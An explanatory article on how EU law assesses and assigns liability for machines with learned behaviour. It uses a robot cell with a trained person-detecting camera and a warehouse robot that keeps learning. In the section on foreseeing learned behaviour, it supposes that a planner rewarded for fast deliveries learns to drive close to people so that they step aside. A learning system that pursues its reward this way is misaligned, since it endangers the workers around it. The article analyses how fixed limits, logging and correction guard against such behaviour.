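# Conformity assessment and liability for machines whose behaviour is learned

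## How the EU checks a product before sale and compensates injury afterwards

Conformity assessment is the process by which a manufacturer shows, before sale, that a product meets legal safety requirements. Product liability law determines who pays if the product still injures someone. The European Union has had rules for both for decades, but they were developed around machines that did what an engineer had specified. Some machines now have learned behaviour, which comes from training data rather than rules a programmer wrote. For example, a camera may have learned to recognise people, or a warehouse robot may adjust its routes as it works. Four EU acts adopted between 2023 and 2026 are relevant to learned behaviour, though much of what they require does not apply yet.

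An ordinary robot cell that stacks boxes on pallets can illustrate both systems. It has an arm, a conveyor, a control unit, a fence, and a light curtain, which is a row of light beams across the opening that stops the arm when someone breaks a beam. The example has to be the whole cell because an arm sold on its own, with no particular job yet, may count in law as "partly completed machinery". Such machinery carries no CE mark, and the company that builds it into a working cell is responsible for the finished cell.

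### Before sale

Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, a company may sell the cell only if it meets the essential health and safety requirements in Annex III, which mostly set goals. The builder first assesses the risks by defining the limits of the machine, including reasonably foreseeable misuse (such as a worker climbing the fence to free a stuck box), listing the hazards, and estimating how likely and how severe each injury would be. The builder then reduces the risks in a fixed order, starting with safer design, such as a slower arm, and then adding protective measures like the fence and the curtain. Warnings and training may address only the risks that remain, so a builder cannot use a sign in place of a fence it could have built.

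EU-OSHA's *Regulation 2023/1230/EU*, a summary by the EU's workplace safety agency, explains that the engineering detail, such as how far the curtain must stand from the arm, comes mainly from standards. The European Commission asks a European standards organisation to draft a standard for the essential requirements. Once the standard's reference appears in the Official Journal, it becomes a harmonised standard, and a product that follows it has a presumption of conformity with the requirements the standard covers. A manufacturer may meet the requirements some other way, but it must then describe in its technical file what it did. If the standards organisations refuse the Commission's request, miss the deadline or deliver something that does not meet the request, and no suitable standard is expected soon, the Commission may write "common specifications", which also give a presumption of conformity.

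In August 2026 EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), a briefing from a French organisation that follows occupational risks, reported that no harmonised standard under the Regulation yet dealt with AI. The essential requirements still apply, so manufacturers have to work out for themselves how to meet them.

Annex I to the Machinery Regulation determines whether anyone outside the company examines a machine before sale. The robot cell is not listed there, so its builder uses module A, "internal production control". The builder draws up the technical file, controls its own production and declares on its sole responsibility that the cell complies.

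If the light curtain's maker sells it separately, it falls under Part B of the list, which includes devices that detect the presence of people. The maker may do its own assessment only if it has followed harmonised standards or common specifications that cover all the relevant requirements. Otherwise the maker must use a notified body, an independent organisation that a member state has designated to assess products under a given law. Products in Part A always require a notified body. Its six entries include vehicle servicing lifts, and the last two cover machine-learning systems with "self-evolving behaviour" that ensure safety functions. The Regulation does not define "self-evolving behaviour".

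Notified bodies are often private organisations. In *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act*, Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues (2026) describe from inside the German accreditation body how private assessors check products while a single public authority in each country assesses and monitors the assessors. They note that scholars have criticised the contractual tie between the assessor and the company whose product it judges. The same tie exists under the Machinery Regulation, since the manufacturer picks the notified body and pays its fee. Safeguards include requiring a manufacturer that applies for a type examination to declare in writing that it has not lodged the same application with another body, and requiring bodies to tell each other about certificates they have refused.

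The manufacturer can choose between three routes through a notified body:

- **Type examination (module B, followed by module C).** The body studies the technical file, examines and tests a specimen, and issues a certificate that lasts at most five years. The manufacturer then makes sure that every later unit matches the specimen. It must return to the body with any modification that may affect conformity.
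- **Unit verification (module G).** The body examines and tests the individual machine, which suits a cell built once for one factory. If no standard prescribes the tests, the body decides which to run.
- **Full quality assurance (module H).** The body audits the manufacturer's system for design, production and testing. It reads the technical file for one model in each category, comes back for periodic audits and may turn up unannounced. It judges mainly the company's method, and the company judges the machine.

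None of this was devised with AI in mind. The modules come from a common template of 2008 that many EU product laws share.

Whichever route applies, the manufacturer must finally sign an EU declaration of conformity, which makes it responsible for the cell's compliance, and put the CE mark on the machine. If a notified body took part, its identification number follows the mark. Member states may not then keep the cell off their markets on safety grounds that the Regulation covers, provided the cell complies. The CE mark is the manufacturer's own statement, though people often mistake it for official approval. A robot cell that went through module A can carry the CE mark without any outside check.

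### After an injury

If the arm strikes a worker, the older kind of claim the worker can bring is based on fault and governed by national law. The worker has to show that somebody failed to take proper care. For example, the employer may have bypassed the curtain to save time, or the builder may never have tested it. If the builder was careful at every step, a fault claim against it fails, even if the cell was dangerous.

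The Council of the European Communities' *Council Directive 85/374/EEC* (1985) added a second route, strict liability for defective products. The injured worker must prove the damage, the defect and the causal link, but not that the producer was careless. The preamble justifies this as the only adequate way to reach "a fair apportionment of the risks inherent in modern technological production". A machine is defective if it does not offer the safety that people are entitled to expect, so it can injure someone without being defective. The producer can also escape liability by proving, for example, that the defect probably arose after it supplied the machine, or that nobody could have discovered the defect with the knowledge available at the time.

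*Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), the new Product Liability Directive, keeps this structure and expressly counts software as a product. Only natural persons can claim under it, and it does not cover property used exclusively for professional purposes. The injured worker can therefore claim for a broken wrist, but the factory's owner cannot claim under the directive for a crushed conveyor. The owner would have to bring a national claim based on contract or fault, which both directives still allow.

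A CE mark on the cell does not defeat the claim. Under the new directive, a product is defective if it lacks either the safety that a person may expect or the safety that the law requires, so a product that meets the legal requirements can still be defective. The builder has a defence if it proves that the defect is *due to* compliance with legal requirements, meaning that the law required the dangerous feature. The 1985 directive has much the same defence for "mandatory regulations". Requirements that set goals seldom force a particular design, and harmonised standards are voluntary. A builder that placed the curtain exactly where a standard recommends, and then learns that a quick worker can still reach the moving arm, would probably struggle to use this defence.

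The assessment has some value in court. Judges must take relevant safety requirements into account when deciding whether a product was defective, and a thorough technical file is decent evidence that the cell was as safe as people could expect.

A breach of safety law helps the worker's claim far more than compliance helps the builder's defence. If the worker shows that the cell did not meet a mandatory safety requirement, the court must presume that it was defective, provided the requirement is meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred. For a worker struck by the arm, a missing interlock on the gate would trigger the presumption, but a missing noise figure in the manual would not. The builder may try to rebut the presumption, which has no equivalent in the 1985 directive. Giving breach more weight than compliance makes sense if the safety requirements are read as a minimum, because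 failing to meet a minimum is much stronger evidence about a product's safety than meeting it.

The technical file that the Machinery Regulation requires should usually still exist when someone brings an injury claim. The builder must keep it for at least ten years after first selling the machine, and most claims under the Product Liability Directive expire ten years after that same date. For injuries that are slow to appear, the expiry period is 25 years, so the builder may no longer have the file when the claim arrives.

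### What changes when behaviour is learned

So far someone could always state what the safety device will do. With the light curtain, an engineer can: if anything breaks a beam, the power goes off, whoever or whatever broke it. Now replace the curtain with a camera and a neural network trained to spot people. The network computes its answer $f_\theta(x)$ from an image $x$ using a set of numbers $\theta$, its parameters. There may be millions of them, and nobody sets them by hand. During training, a program shows the network example images $x_i$ with the correct answers $y_i$ ("person" or "no person"), measures the error $L$, and nudges every parameter in the direction that makes the error smaller. It repeats this many times, looking for parameters that give a low average error over the $n$ examples:

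$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L\big(f_\theta(x_i),\, y_i\big)$$

This procedure never produces a list of what the system will do with images it has not seen, and nobody could write one. The number of different images that even a black-and-white camera with 640 by 480 pixels and 256 shades of grey can produce has about 740,000 digits. Nearly all of them are noise that no factory would produce, but there are still far too many realistic ones, such as a worker in a dark jacket crouching half hidden behind a pallet, to test one by one. Hand-written software also meets more inputs than anyone can test, but an engineer can read its rules and reason about whole classes of cases at once, which is much harder with a large trained network.

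A frozen model's parameters stay fixed while it is in use. Apart from any built-in randomness, it gives the same answer to the same image in year five as on the day of the test. The test results therefore remain true of the model, though they may guarantee little about untested images. Under continual learning, the parameters or other stored information change during use. Two cells that start out identical can then come to behave differently in different factories, and the specimen that a notified body examined may no longer match either of them.

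EU legislators have recognised the difference between machines that keep learning after sale and those that don't. Courts applying the Product Liability Directive must consider the effect of "any ability to continue to learn" after sale. The AI Omnibus, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), amends the EU's general law on AI (the AI Act) and the Machinery Regulation. It includes a list of AI types for the designation of notified bodies under the AI Act, with a separate code for "AI systems that learn from their environment". The list does not explain this phrase, which could also describe a robot that learned by trial and error before sale and then stopped learning.

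### When the four acts apply

As of 5 December 2026, no court can have applied the new rules that matter most here. The Machinery Regulation's product requirements, the new Product Liability Directive and the AI Act's duties for "high-risk" systems (those under its strictest rules short of a ban) all start to apply later. Other parts of the AI Act already apply, including the bans on certain practices and the duties for general-purpose models, according to *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force*, a summary by the law firm Steptoe. Disputes over those parts could already reach a court, but would have little bearing on whether a robot cell is safe.

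The rules for machinery change all at once. TÜV NORD's *Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, a guide from a German testing company, stresses that manufacturers get no period in which they may choose between the old Machinery Directive and the new Regulation. Liability rules will change more slowly, because the 1985 directive continues to govern every product first sold or put into service before 9 December 2026. A cell sold on 8 December 2026 could lead to a claim under the old rules as late as 2036.

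The new directive originally covered products placed on the market *after* 9 December, which would have left products first sold on that day under neither directive. The Council of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* changed the wording to "after 8 December", and the Official Journal published the correction in May 2026. Member states must publish the final judgments that their appeal and highest courts give under the new directive, and the Commission must collect them in a public database, so the first rulings should be easy to find.

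| Act | Subject | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Machinery Regulation | Safety of machinery before sale | Rules on notified bodies since 20 January 2024; product requirements from 20 January 2027 |
| Product Liability Directive | Compensation for harm from defective products | Products first sold or put into service from 9 December 2026 |
| AI Act | AI systems and models | In force since 1 August 2024; first bans since 2 February 2025; general date 2 August 2026; high-risk duties from 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in its Annex III and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products under its Annex I |
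| AI Omnibus | Amendments to the AI Act and the Machinery Regulation | In force since 27 July 2026; the AI requirements that the Commission must add to the Machinery Regulation are to apply by 2 August 2028 |

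## A trained camera that stops a robot: when an outside body must assess it

Suppose the builder of the palletising cell replaces the light curtain with a camera above the opening. The camera uses a neural network to classify each picture as "person" or "no person", and the arm stops if it detects a person. The camera's maker trained the network on labelled pictures and then froze it. Whether a notified body must examine the camera before sale depends on whether it has "self-evolving behaviour", a phrase the Machinery Regulation does not define. Assessors and lawyers disagree about whether the phrase covers frozen networks.

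### The trigger in Annex I

Two entries in Part A of Annex I to the European Union's Machinery Regulation, as consolidated in May 2026, deal with machine learning. Item 5 covers safety components that ensure a safety function and have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches". Item 6 covers machinery with such systems built in, if the systems have not been placed on the market separately, and it applies "in respect only of those systems". If a robot has a built-in vision system of this kind, the notified body examines the vision system, and the robot's maker normally assesses the rest of the robot, including the gripper.

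Both items apply only if the product has a safety function, meaning one that serves a protective measure and whose failure could increase a risk. The camera has one, because the arm keeps moving if the network misses a worker. Many learned systems in a factory have none. A camera that looks for torn boxes endangers no one when it makes a mistake. A network that plans the arm's movements may also have no safety function, as long as a fence and a light curtain keep people away from the arm regardless of what the network does. If the builder removes the fence because the planner is supposed to steer the arm around people, the planner acquires a safety function.

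The product must also use machine learning. The Regulation does not define this term either, but a network trained on labelled pictures is a standard example. If a camera follows an engineer's rule to stop the arm whenever more than a set number of pixels change, it does not use machine learning. Its software can still be a safety component, but items 5 and 6 do not cover it.

"Safety component" has a narrower meaning in the Regulation than in ordinary speech. The component may be pure software, but it must be sold independently, its failure must endanger people, and the machine must be able to work without it or with a normal part in its place. The arm could stack boxes without the camera, so a camera sold on its own qualifies. A camera that the robot's maker builds in and never sells separately does not qualify, but item 6 covers that case. Item 6 does not apply to a cell builder who buys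 a separately sold camera and installs it, because the camera's maker was already subject to item 5.

### Whether a frozen network is "self-evolving"

On the broad reading, any trained model counts. The Danish Technological Institute's *Type examination of machines that use AI for safety functions* gives a working definition: software that uses machine learning and operates on generalisations from data, whether it is trained before or during operation. The Institute's certification arm, Dancert, is a notified body under the Regulation. Its example of a product that needs type examination is a safety camera that detects people around robots, almost exactly the camera in this case.

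The testing company Intertek (2025) reaches the same result with what it calls a "capability-based" interpretation. It argues that the unpredictability of a trained model comes from the learning process, and that freezing the parameters afterwards does not remove it. Its interpretation would include pre-trained networks, combinations of several learned models, and systems that learned by trial and error and were then frozen. Intertek also notes that the vast majority of deployed models are frozen. The broad reading therefore covers most machine learning in safety functions, while the narrow reading covers only a small minority.

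On the narrow reading, the Regulation's AI rules cover only systems that continue to learn. *Die EU-Maschinenverordnung* (Launer and Karrasch, 2026), a slide deck by two lawyers at Osborne Clarke, excludes any system that has finished its training and no longer develops. TÜV AI.Lab's *Analyse zu KI-Anforderungen in der EU-Gesetzgebung und Auswirkungen eines Sektor-Exits* (2026) also concludes that the rules don't cover fully trained systems, and adds that these systems matter most in practice.

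Several of these organisations have an interest in the answer. The Danish Technological Institute and Intertek sell the kind of assessment that the broad reading would make compulsory. TÜV AI.Lab has interests on both sides. It is owned by five German testing companies, which could incline it towards the broad reading, but it wrote its paper to argue against taking machinery and other sectors out of the AI Act, and that argument is stronger if the machinery rules leave a large gap.

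The wording gives the narrow reading good support. "Self-evolving" most naturally describes behaviour that changes by itself, and a frozen network's behaviour does not change. If every trained model were self-evolving, the phrase would also add almost nothing to "using machine learning approaches", and lawyers generally assume that each phrase in a statute has some effect. A defender of the broad reading could answer that "self-evolving" excludes products that were designed with the help of machine learning but whose behaviour was not learned, such as a light curtain whose position a program optimised. Annex III also supports the narrow reading, because it requires the risk assessment to cover hazards that may arise during the machine's lifecycle as an "intended evolution" of its self-evolving behaviour, and a frozen camera has no intended evolution after sale.

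Both sides can cite recital 55 of the Regulation, which *Regulierte Intelligenz* (Gorenflos López, 2025) reproduces in German. The recital limits third-party assessment of safety software to systems with self-evolving behaviour. It then exempts software that can neither learn nor develop further and is also programmed only to carry out certain automated functions. A frozen network arguably meets the first condition. It is less clear that it meets the second, since nobody wrote rules for recognising a person. Launer and Karrasch list the two conditions as separate exclusions, which exempts more software than the recital does. They also list an exclusion for fully trained systems that does not appear in the recital.

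This does not prove the broad reading. Software that misses the exemption must still be "self-evolving" before Part A applies, so the recital leaves the cases in between unresolved. Gorenflos López, who works for the German machine builders' association VDMA, placed the recital's two descriptions at opposite ends of a scale with many conceivable gradations between them, and suggested that the official guide might ("evtl.", perhaps) settle the matter. The frozen camera is one of these gradations, and a camera that learns what the empty cell looks like on the day of installation and then stops learning would be another.

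The word "partially" probably doesn't support the broad reading. CEN's *Gap-analysis of harmonised standards for machinery against the new Machinery Regulation* (2024), a record of questions and answers from a webinar held by the European standards organisation, explains that the drafters added the word because a manufacturer might otherwise have escaped Part A by leaving room for a tiny manual adjustment. Any amount of self-evolving behaviour is therefore enough, but there still has to be some.

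At the same webinar, a participant stated the narrow view that self-evolving means, for example, further learning during operation, and that other AI systems face no special requirements. The unsigned written answer proposed a different test, under which a system is self-evolving if nobody can predict how it will react. Most frozen networks would probably count as self-evolving under that test, since nobody can say in advance what they will do with every untested picture. Another participant objected that if predictability is the criterion, the law should use that word and define it. A system that keeps learning within very tight limits might also be predictable enough to fall outside the test, even though it is the clearest example of self-evolving behaviour.

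The Regulation's wording somewhat favours the narrow reading, but the reasons given for the listing fit the broad reading better. The Danish Technological Institute observes that the Regulation explains the listing by characteristics such as dependence on data, opacity and autonomy. A frozen network also depends on its training data and is just as hard to inspect as one that keeps learning.

### Why learned safety functions are in Part A

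Under Article 6 of the Machinery Regulation, the Commission may add a category of machinery to Annex I, remove one, or move one between Parts A and B, but it must first assess how serious the category's inherent risk is by combining the probability of harm with its severity. It must consider, among other things, how many people the hazard could affect, how often and for how long they would be exposed, whether an injury would be reversible and whether people could avoid it. For safety components, it also considers how likely serious consequences are if the component fails. This is especially important for a camera that has replaced a light curtain, because there may be nothing else to stop the arm.

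Under Article 6(7), a category with a serious inherent risk belongs in Part A if at least one of these conditions holds:

- No harmonised standards or common specifications cover the relevant essential requirements.
- Similar serious accidents keep happening because of risks that remain after the manufacturer's protective measures.
- Manufacturers keep misapplying the standards, and market surveillance has not led to major improvements.
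- Existing methods of risk assessment are uncertain for a new category of machinery or technology.

If none of them holds, the category goes into Part B.

Parliament and the Council wrote items 5 and 6 into the annex themselves and did not have to apply these conditions, but the conditions are a reasonable guide to why the items are there. The two that depend on a history of accidents or of misused standards cannot be the explanation, because there can be no such history without products. In *Einhaltung der Anforderungen von KI-Systemen (Konformitätsbewertungen)* (2025), a written reply to members of parliament, the German federal government stated that it knew of no market-ready product that fell under item 6. It did not explain which reading of the item it had in mind, and on the broad reading, one machine with a built-in trained person detector would have been enough to prove it wrong.

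The other two conditions fit well. EUROGIP reported that harmonised standards for AI were still missing in August, and methods of risk assessment are less settled for learned functions. An engineer can estimate how often a relay will fail by testing many similar relays, but there is much less agreement on how to estimate the probability that a network will miss a crouching worker in a dark jacket.

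Both conditions apply to a frozen network as much as to one that keeps learning, which is probably the best argument for the broad reading. The argument is limited, however, because the conditions help explain why a category should be in Part A, while the dispute is about which category the legislators described.

Missing standards and uncertain methods are also temporary problems. If standards appear and the methods improve, the Commission could move learned safety functions to Part B by a delegated act, which takes effect unless Parliament or the Council objects within two months (either can extend the period by two more). The Commission has ordered a study of accident data for high-risk machinery. According to the draft minutes in the European Commission's *10th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2026), stakeholders asked in April whether the study might lead to changes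 in Annex I, and the Commission replied that any change would go through the usual consultation. The study relies mainly on workplace accidents, so it can contain little about safety functions that manufacturers have barely begun to sell. A decision to move items 5 and 6 would therefore have to rest mostly on other evidence.

### How the wording narrowed after 2021

The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021) started from a wider idea. Its explanatory memorandum warned that manufacturers might be unable to carry out a full risk assessment of machine-learning applications before sale. It added that the list of high-risk machines was 15 years old and needed new entries, such as "machinery embedding AI systems, which fulfil a safety function". A robot with a frozen person detector would almost certainly have fitted that description.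 The Commission also wanted to abolish self-assessment for all high-risk machines.

The Regulation that Parliament and the Council adopted in 2023 is narrower on both points. Manufacturers of Part B products can still assess their own products under certain conditions, and Part A refers to "self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches" rather than the memorandum's "AI systems".

Dropping the Commission's term, "AI systems", is good evidence that the legislators meant to exempt some AI, but weak evidence that they meant to exempt frozen networks in particular. "AI systems" can also include programs that involve no learning, such as a large set of rules that experts wrote by hand, and the new wording excludes those on either reading. Supporters of the narrow reading can still fairly ask why legislators who wanted to include every trained model did not write "machine learning".

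### What the dispute changes for manufacturers

If item 5 does not cover the separately sold camera, Part B, item 15 does. The light curtain falls under the same entry.

| Product | Broad reading | Narrow reading |
|---|---|---|
| Camera with a frozen network, sold separately to stop machines | Part A, item 5: always a notified body | Part B, item 15: self-assessment only if harmonised standards or common specifications for such devices cover everything relevant |
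| The same network built into a robot and not sold separately | Part A, item 6: notified body for that system | Outside Annex I: self-assessment |
| Separately sold camera whose network keeps learning in use | Part A, item 5: always a notified body | Part A, item 5: always a notified body |
| Separately sold camera that follows hand-written rules to stop machines | Part B, item 15 | Part B, item 15 |
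| Camera that only checks the quality of products | No entry applies | No entry applies |

For the camera sold separately, the choice of reading will probably matter little in early 2027. Even if item 15 is the right entry, the camera's maker will struggle to meet the condition for self-assessment while no harmonised standard deals with AI. The European Commission's April minutes contain a similar warning that Part B products with digital elements may need a notified body where no suitable standard covers those elements. A maker who favours the narrow reading could still argue that the requirements for self-evolving systems do not apply to a camera whose network is frozen, so ordinary standards for optical detectors are enough. This would be a bold argument, since the general requirements for reliable control systems apply to the network either way.

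The choice between the narrow and broad readings has the most financial effect when the network is built into a robot, because it decides whether outside assessment is compulsory or not required at all (unless the robot is in Annex I for some other reason). Under the narrow reading, a network that its maker sells as a separate camera may need assessment by a notified body, while the same network inside a robot does not, although a worker whom it fails to detect is in the same danger. This difference is only a weak reason to prefer the broad reading, because the Regulation already treats conventional detectors unevenly in the same way.

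Some makers of person detectors already hold type-examination certificates under the old Machinery Directive. These remain valid until they expire, but the products must also meet any new requirements that apply. The April minutes indicate that a maker can ask a notified body for a supplementary certificate covering just AI safety, cybersecurity, or both, instead of repeating the whole examination.

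A robot maker that has to choose before the question is settled faces unequal risks. If it self-assesses and an authority later adopts the broad reading, it will have used the wrong procedure, and the authority can require it to correct this and ultimately restrict sales or order a recall. If it pays for an examination that turns out to be unnecessary, it loses the fee and probably some months. Using a notified body is therefore the safer choice, but the Regulation provides no voluntary route through one, because Article 25(4) prescribes module A for machinery outside Annex I. Even so, an authority is unlikely to punish a manufacturer for an extra examination. A suitable body may also be hard to find. In July 2025 the German government found none in Germany with a designation for item 6, and the Danish Technological Institute describes itself as one of the few organisations in Europe approved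 to examine such products.

### The unfinished official guide

Manufacturers have been waiting for the Commission's guide to the Regulation to explain the term. At the webinar in February 2024, one participant described "a lot of confusion on the market" and asked for an official interpretation soon. The Commission had other priorities and did not expect to start on the guide before that summer. The Machinery Regulation Editorial Group first met in January 2025, and its *Call for expression of interest* (2025) invited experts to join the work in March.

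Work on the AI chapter has gone slowly. According to the Machinery Regulation Editorial Group's *Machinery Experts Group Meeting 07 November 2025* (2025), the subgroup on AI-powered safety functions had 41 members and planned three drafting teams, each due to produce a text by 12 January 2026. The Machinery Regulation Editorial Group's *Status report following Editorial Group meeting on 09.04.2026* (2026) then recorded a "wide variety of positions" in the subgroup. Its leader, Stefano Boy, had written a "base" proposal for the others to comment on, and the subgroup scheduled meetings for June and July to prepare a final draft. Boy also chairs the group in which national market surveillance authorities for machinery cooperate, so he works with the people who will enforce the rule.

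IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, a running update from a company that sells CE-marking software, reports that the draft on AI safety functions still lacked full approval within the editorial group in October 2026, after the summer meetings. Four other chapters came out that month, on cybersecurity, seat restraints, vibration and overhead power lines, and the Commission's machinery expert group endorsed them on 5 November. As of the page's last update on 11 November, the Commission still planned to publish its whole guide before the end of the year but had not given a date. If the AI chapter is published on that schedule, manufacturers will have a few weeks at most to act on it before the Regulation applies on 20 January 2027. IBF Solutions also reports that a joint position presented to the expert group asked for the AI provisions to start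 at least 24 months after the guide has settled their interpretation.

An agreed chapter would help a great deal, because notified bodies and authorities would probably follow it, but it could not settle the question. The Commission confirmed in April that the guide will be purely supportive and non-binding. In a discussion of seat belts at the same meeting, member states warned that courts would follow the legal text over any interpretation in the guide. The written answers from CEN's webinar describe who would decide instead. The Commission's consultants on harmonised standards would look at the question first, when they review draft standards. National market surveillance authorities would take the legal decisions, for instance when they find a robot on sale whose maker used the wrong procedure. If the disagreement continued, the EU Court of Justice would have to decide what "self-evolving"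 means.

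## A warehouse robot that keeps learning: what its design must guarantee

The essential requirements in Annex III to the Machinery Regulation bind a manufacturer whether or not a notified body examines its product, and several of them concern machines that keep changing after sale. A good test case is a mobile robot that carries boxes between shelves and packing stations in a warehouse where people also walk. Its planner, the software that chooses routes and speeds, keeps learning from experience at the customer's site. It may learn that one aisle is usually empty after four o'clock and start driving the robot through it faster. Because of this continued learning, the robot has self-evolving behaviour even on the narrow reading of that phrase.

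Annex III mostly sets goals, so the designs described here are plausible ways to meet them rather than legal requirements. If a manufacturer cannot fully reach a goal given the state of the art, it must come as close as possible.

### Foreseeing what the robot will learn

The designer starts with the General Principles in the European Union's Regulation. These require the risk assessment to cover hazards, foreseeable at the time of sale, from the "intended evolution" of the robot's behaviour. Recital 32 in the European Union's original text adds software updates that the manufacturer foresees at that time.

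The designer can list what learning can change, such as the route, the speed and the order of jobs, and over what range, even though nobody can list every route the planner might come to use. Assessors can then assume that the planner will pick the most dangerous combination, perhaps full speed round a blind corner with the heaviest load. If the robot is safe under that assumption, the particular behaviour it learns matters much less.

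The word "intended" leaves some room for argument. Suppose the training rewards short delivery times, and the planner learns to drive the robot close to people because they then step aside. The manufacturer could argue that it intended only faster deliveries. The argument would probably fail, because the hazard is a foreseeable result of learning that the manufacturer did intend. Section 1.2.1 also requires that errors in the control system's logic do not lead to hazardous situations.

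The assessment must also cover interactions between machines that are controlled to work as an integral whole, which may well include a fleet of robots under one traffic system. If two robots' planners learn the same shortcut, the robots can start to meet at a corner where neither used to drive.

### Fixed limits around the learned part

Section 1.2.1, on control systems, contains the central rule for learning machines. The manufacturer must establish the limits of the safety functions in its risk assessment. Neither the machine nor its operators may then change settings or rules in a way that could lead to a hazardous situation, even during the learning phase. The rule covers all control systems, whether or not they learn, so the manufacturer must also prevent a warehouse manager from raising the top speed to a dangerous level.

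The rule allows learning as long as the resulting changes could not be dangerous. But it is very hard to show that no future change to a learned planner could be dangerous. Building the robot so that changes to the planner cannot have dangerous effects is easier.

For speed, the engineer can do this with a fixed limiter between the planner and the motors. A laser scanner measures the clear distance $d$ ahead. If the robot needs a time $t$ to react and then brakes at a rate $a$, it can stop within that distance only if its speed $v$ satisfies

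$$v\,t + \frac{v^2}{2a} \le d$$

With a reaction time of half a second and braking of 1 m/s², a clear distance of 3 metres permits a speed of 2 m/s, and 1 metre permits 1 m/s. The planner may request any speed, but the motors receive the lower of the requested and permitted speeds. The planner cannot write to the limiter's memory, so nothing it learns can alter the formula.

The limiter works reliably only if the numbers in it are right. If a heavy load or a dusty floor halves the braking, the robot needs 5 metres to stop from 2 m/s, so the engineer has to use the worst braking that the risk assessment foresees. The engineer also has to add a margin for a person walking towards the robot, which shortens the distance available for stopping. Section 1.2.1 also requires protective devices to remain fully effective or give a stop command, so the robot has to stop if dirt blinds the scanner.

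Other hazards need their own limits. A tall load can topple in a sharp turn even at a speed the limiter permits, so the engineer also caps how sharply the robot may turn. A robot that learns to wait in front of a fire exit is dangerous even when stationary, and a map of places where it may not stop would deal with that.

If the fixed parts are enough to keep people safe, the planner has no safety function, and its learning does not by itself make outside assessment compulsory.

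### The defined task and movement space

Section 1.2.1 adds three duties for machines that have self-evolving behaviour or logic and are meant to work with some degree of autonomy. These duties apply whether or not the learned part ensures a safety function, so they cover the warehouse robot even if its planner has no safety function.

First, the control system must not cause the robot to perform actions beyond its "defined task and movement space". The movement space is fairly easy to enforce. When the robot is installed, a technician draws the boundaries on a map, and a fixed program compares the robot's position with the map and stops it at the edge. The program should also stop the robot when its position is uncertain, because the comparison is then unreliable. The instructions for use must specify the characteristics of the intended travel areas, working areas and danger zones.

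Recital 12 describes machines that work on defined tasks but can learn "new actions in this context", so the robot is allowed to find new ways to carry boxes but not to take on a different job. If it learns to shorten a journey by pushing an empty pallet aside, it is arguably doing more than carrying boxes. The engineer can prevent this with a bumper that stops the drive on contact.

### What the robot must record

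The second requirement for self-evolving machines is to record data on the safety-related decisions of software-based safety systems. Two other recording requirements apply to machines generally.

| What the robot records | Which machines | How long |
|---|---|---|
| Interventions, and versions of safety software uploaded after sale (section 1.2.1) | All | Five years after the upload |
| Data on safety-related decisions (section 1.2.1) | Self-evolving machines with software-based safety systems | One year after collection |
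| Evidence of interventions in the software, and of changes to the software or its configuration (section 1.1.9) | All | No period stated |

If the manufacturer uploads a new version of the limiter in June 2028, the log must cover that version until June 2033. The robot may delete its record of a braking decision made on 3 May 2029 after one year. The five-year rule is badly drafted. It requires the log to be "enabled" for five years but does not expressly require anyone to keep the data for that long. The log would serve no purpose, however, if someone could wipe it after a week. The five years also run from "such upload", so the rule gives no start date for an intervention that involved no upload. A cautious manufacturer would keep every entry for five years.

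The Regulation does not specify how detailed the record of decisions must be, and storage needs depend heavily on that detail. If the limiter writes 100 bytes ten times a second, a robot that runs continuously produces about 32 gigabytes a year. If the robot instead makes safety decisions from camera images and stores each one-megabyte image at the same rate, it produces about 315 terabytes a year. An engineer might store only the images around each stop, but an authority investigating why the robot failed to detect someone would need the images in which it did not stop.

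The two logs in section 1.2.1 may not capture the robot's learning. If the planner has no safety function, its decisions don't have to be logged as those of a safety system, and a robot that adjusts its own parameters creates no upload to log. Section 1.1.9 may fill this gap because it requires evidence of any modification of the installed software or its configuration, which arguably includes changes the robot makes to itself. Saving a dated copy of the planner's parameters every night would be a simple way to comply.

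Both logs in section 1.2.1 exist "exclusively" to demonstrate conformity when an authority makes a reasoned request. Whether an injured worker can use them in court is a separate question. The logging rules may also expand. Under the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the AI Omnibus, the requirements that the Commission must add to Annex III for high-risk AI have to reflect the AI Act's article on logs, among other provisions.

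### Correcting the robot "at all times"

The third duty is to ensure that the robot can be corrected at all times to maintain its inherent safety. The Regulation does not define "correct" or specify who must be able to do it. Stopping the robot is not enough, because a robot that has learned to cut a corner will cut it again after a restart.

Correction is also harder for a learned planner than for ordinary software, since no single line of code contains the bad habit. The engineer can provide two tools. One restores an earlier copy of the parameters and switches learning off, which removes the habit along with everything useful the robot has learned since. The other adds a fixed rule on top of the planner, such as a no-go area at the corner, which leaves the habit in place but makes it harmless. Both should work on site, because correction that depends on the manufacturer's server is not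 possible "at all times" if the connection fails or the manufacturer goes out of business.

Correcting the robot can create new problems. Someone must test the corrected robot, and a large enough change after sale can legally make it a new product. An attacker can also reach the robot through the channel a technician uses to correct it.

### Working among people

Section 1.1.6, on ergonomics, requires the designer to reduce the operator's discomfort, fatigue and stress as far as possible. Under the same section, a self-evolving machine should also, where relevant, react suitably to people and let operators know, in a form they can understand, what it is about to do and the reason for it.

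A lamp that projects the next few metres of the path onto the floor would show people where the robot is about to go. It should take the path from the commands that the motors are about to receive, so that the projection stays correct when learning changes the robot's routes. This matters because people who work beside the robot for months come to rely on its old routes. Explaining why the robot chose a path is more difficult, since a learned planner's choice may have no reason that anyone can put into words. A display could at least show the facts that constrained the choice, such as a blocked aisle.

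The Regulation defines an operator as someone who installs, operates, adjusts, maintains, cleans, repairs or moves the machine. A packer who only walks past may not be an operator, but is an "exposed person" when inside the danger zone. A floor projection has the practical advantage that everyone can see it.

The same section includes the older principle of avoiding a machine-determined work rate, which becomes more important when the machine learns. A robot that learns to deliver boxes faster also sets the pace for the people who empty them. The engineer could let them call for the next box, or use a control outside the learned part to cap the delivery rate.

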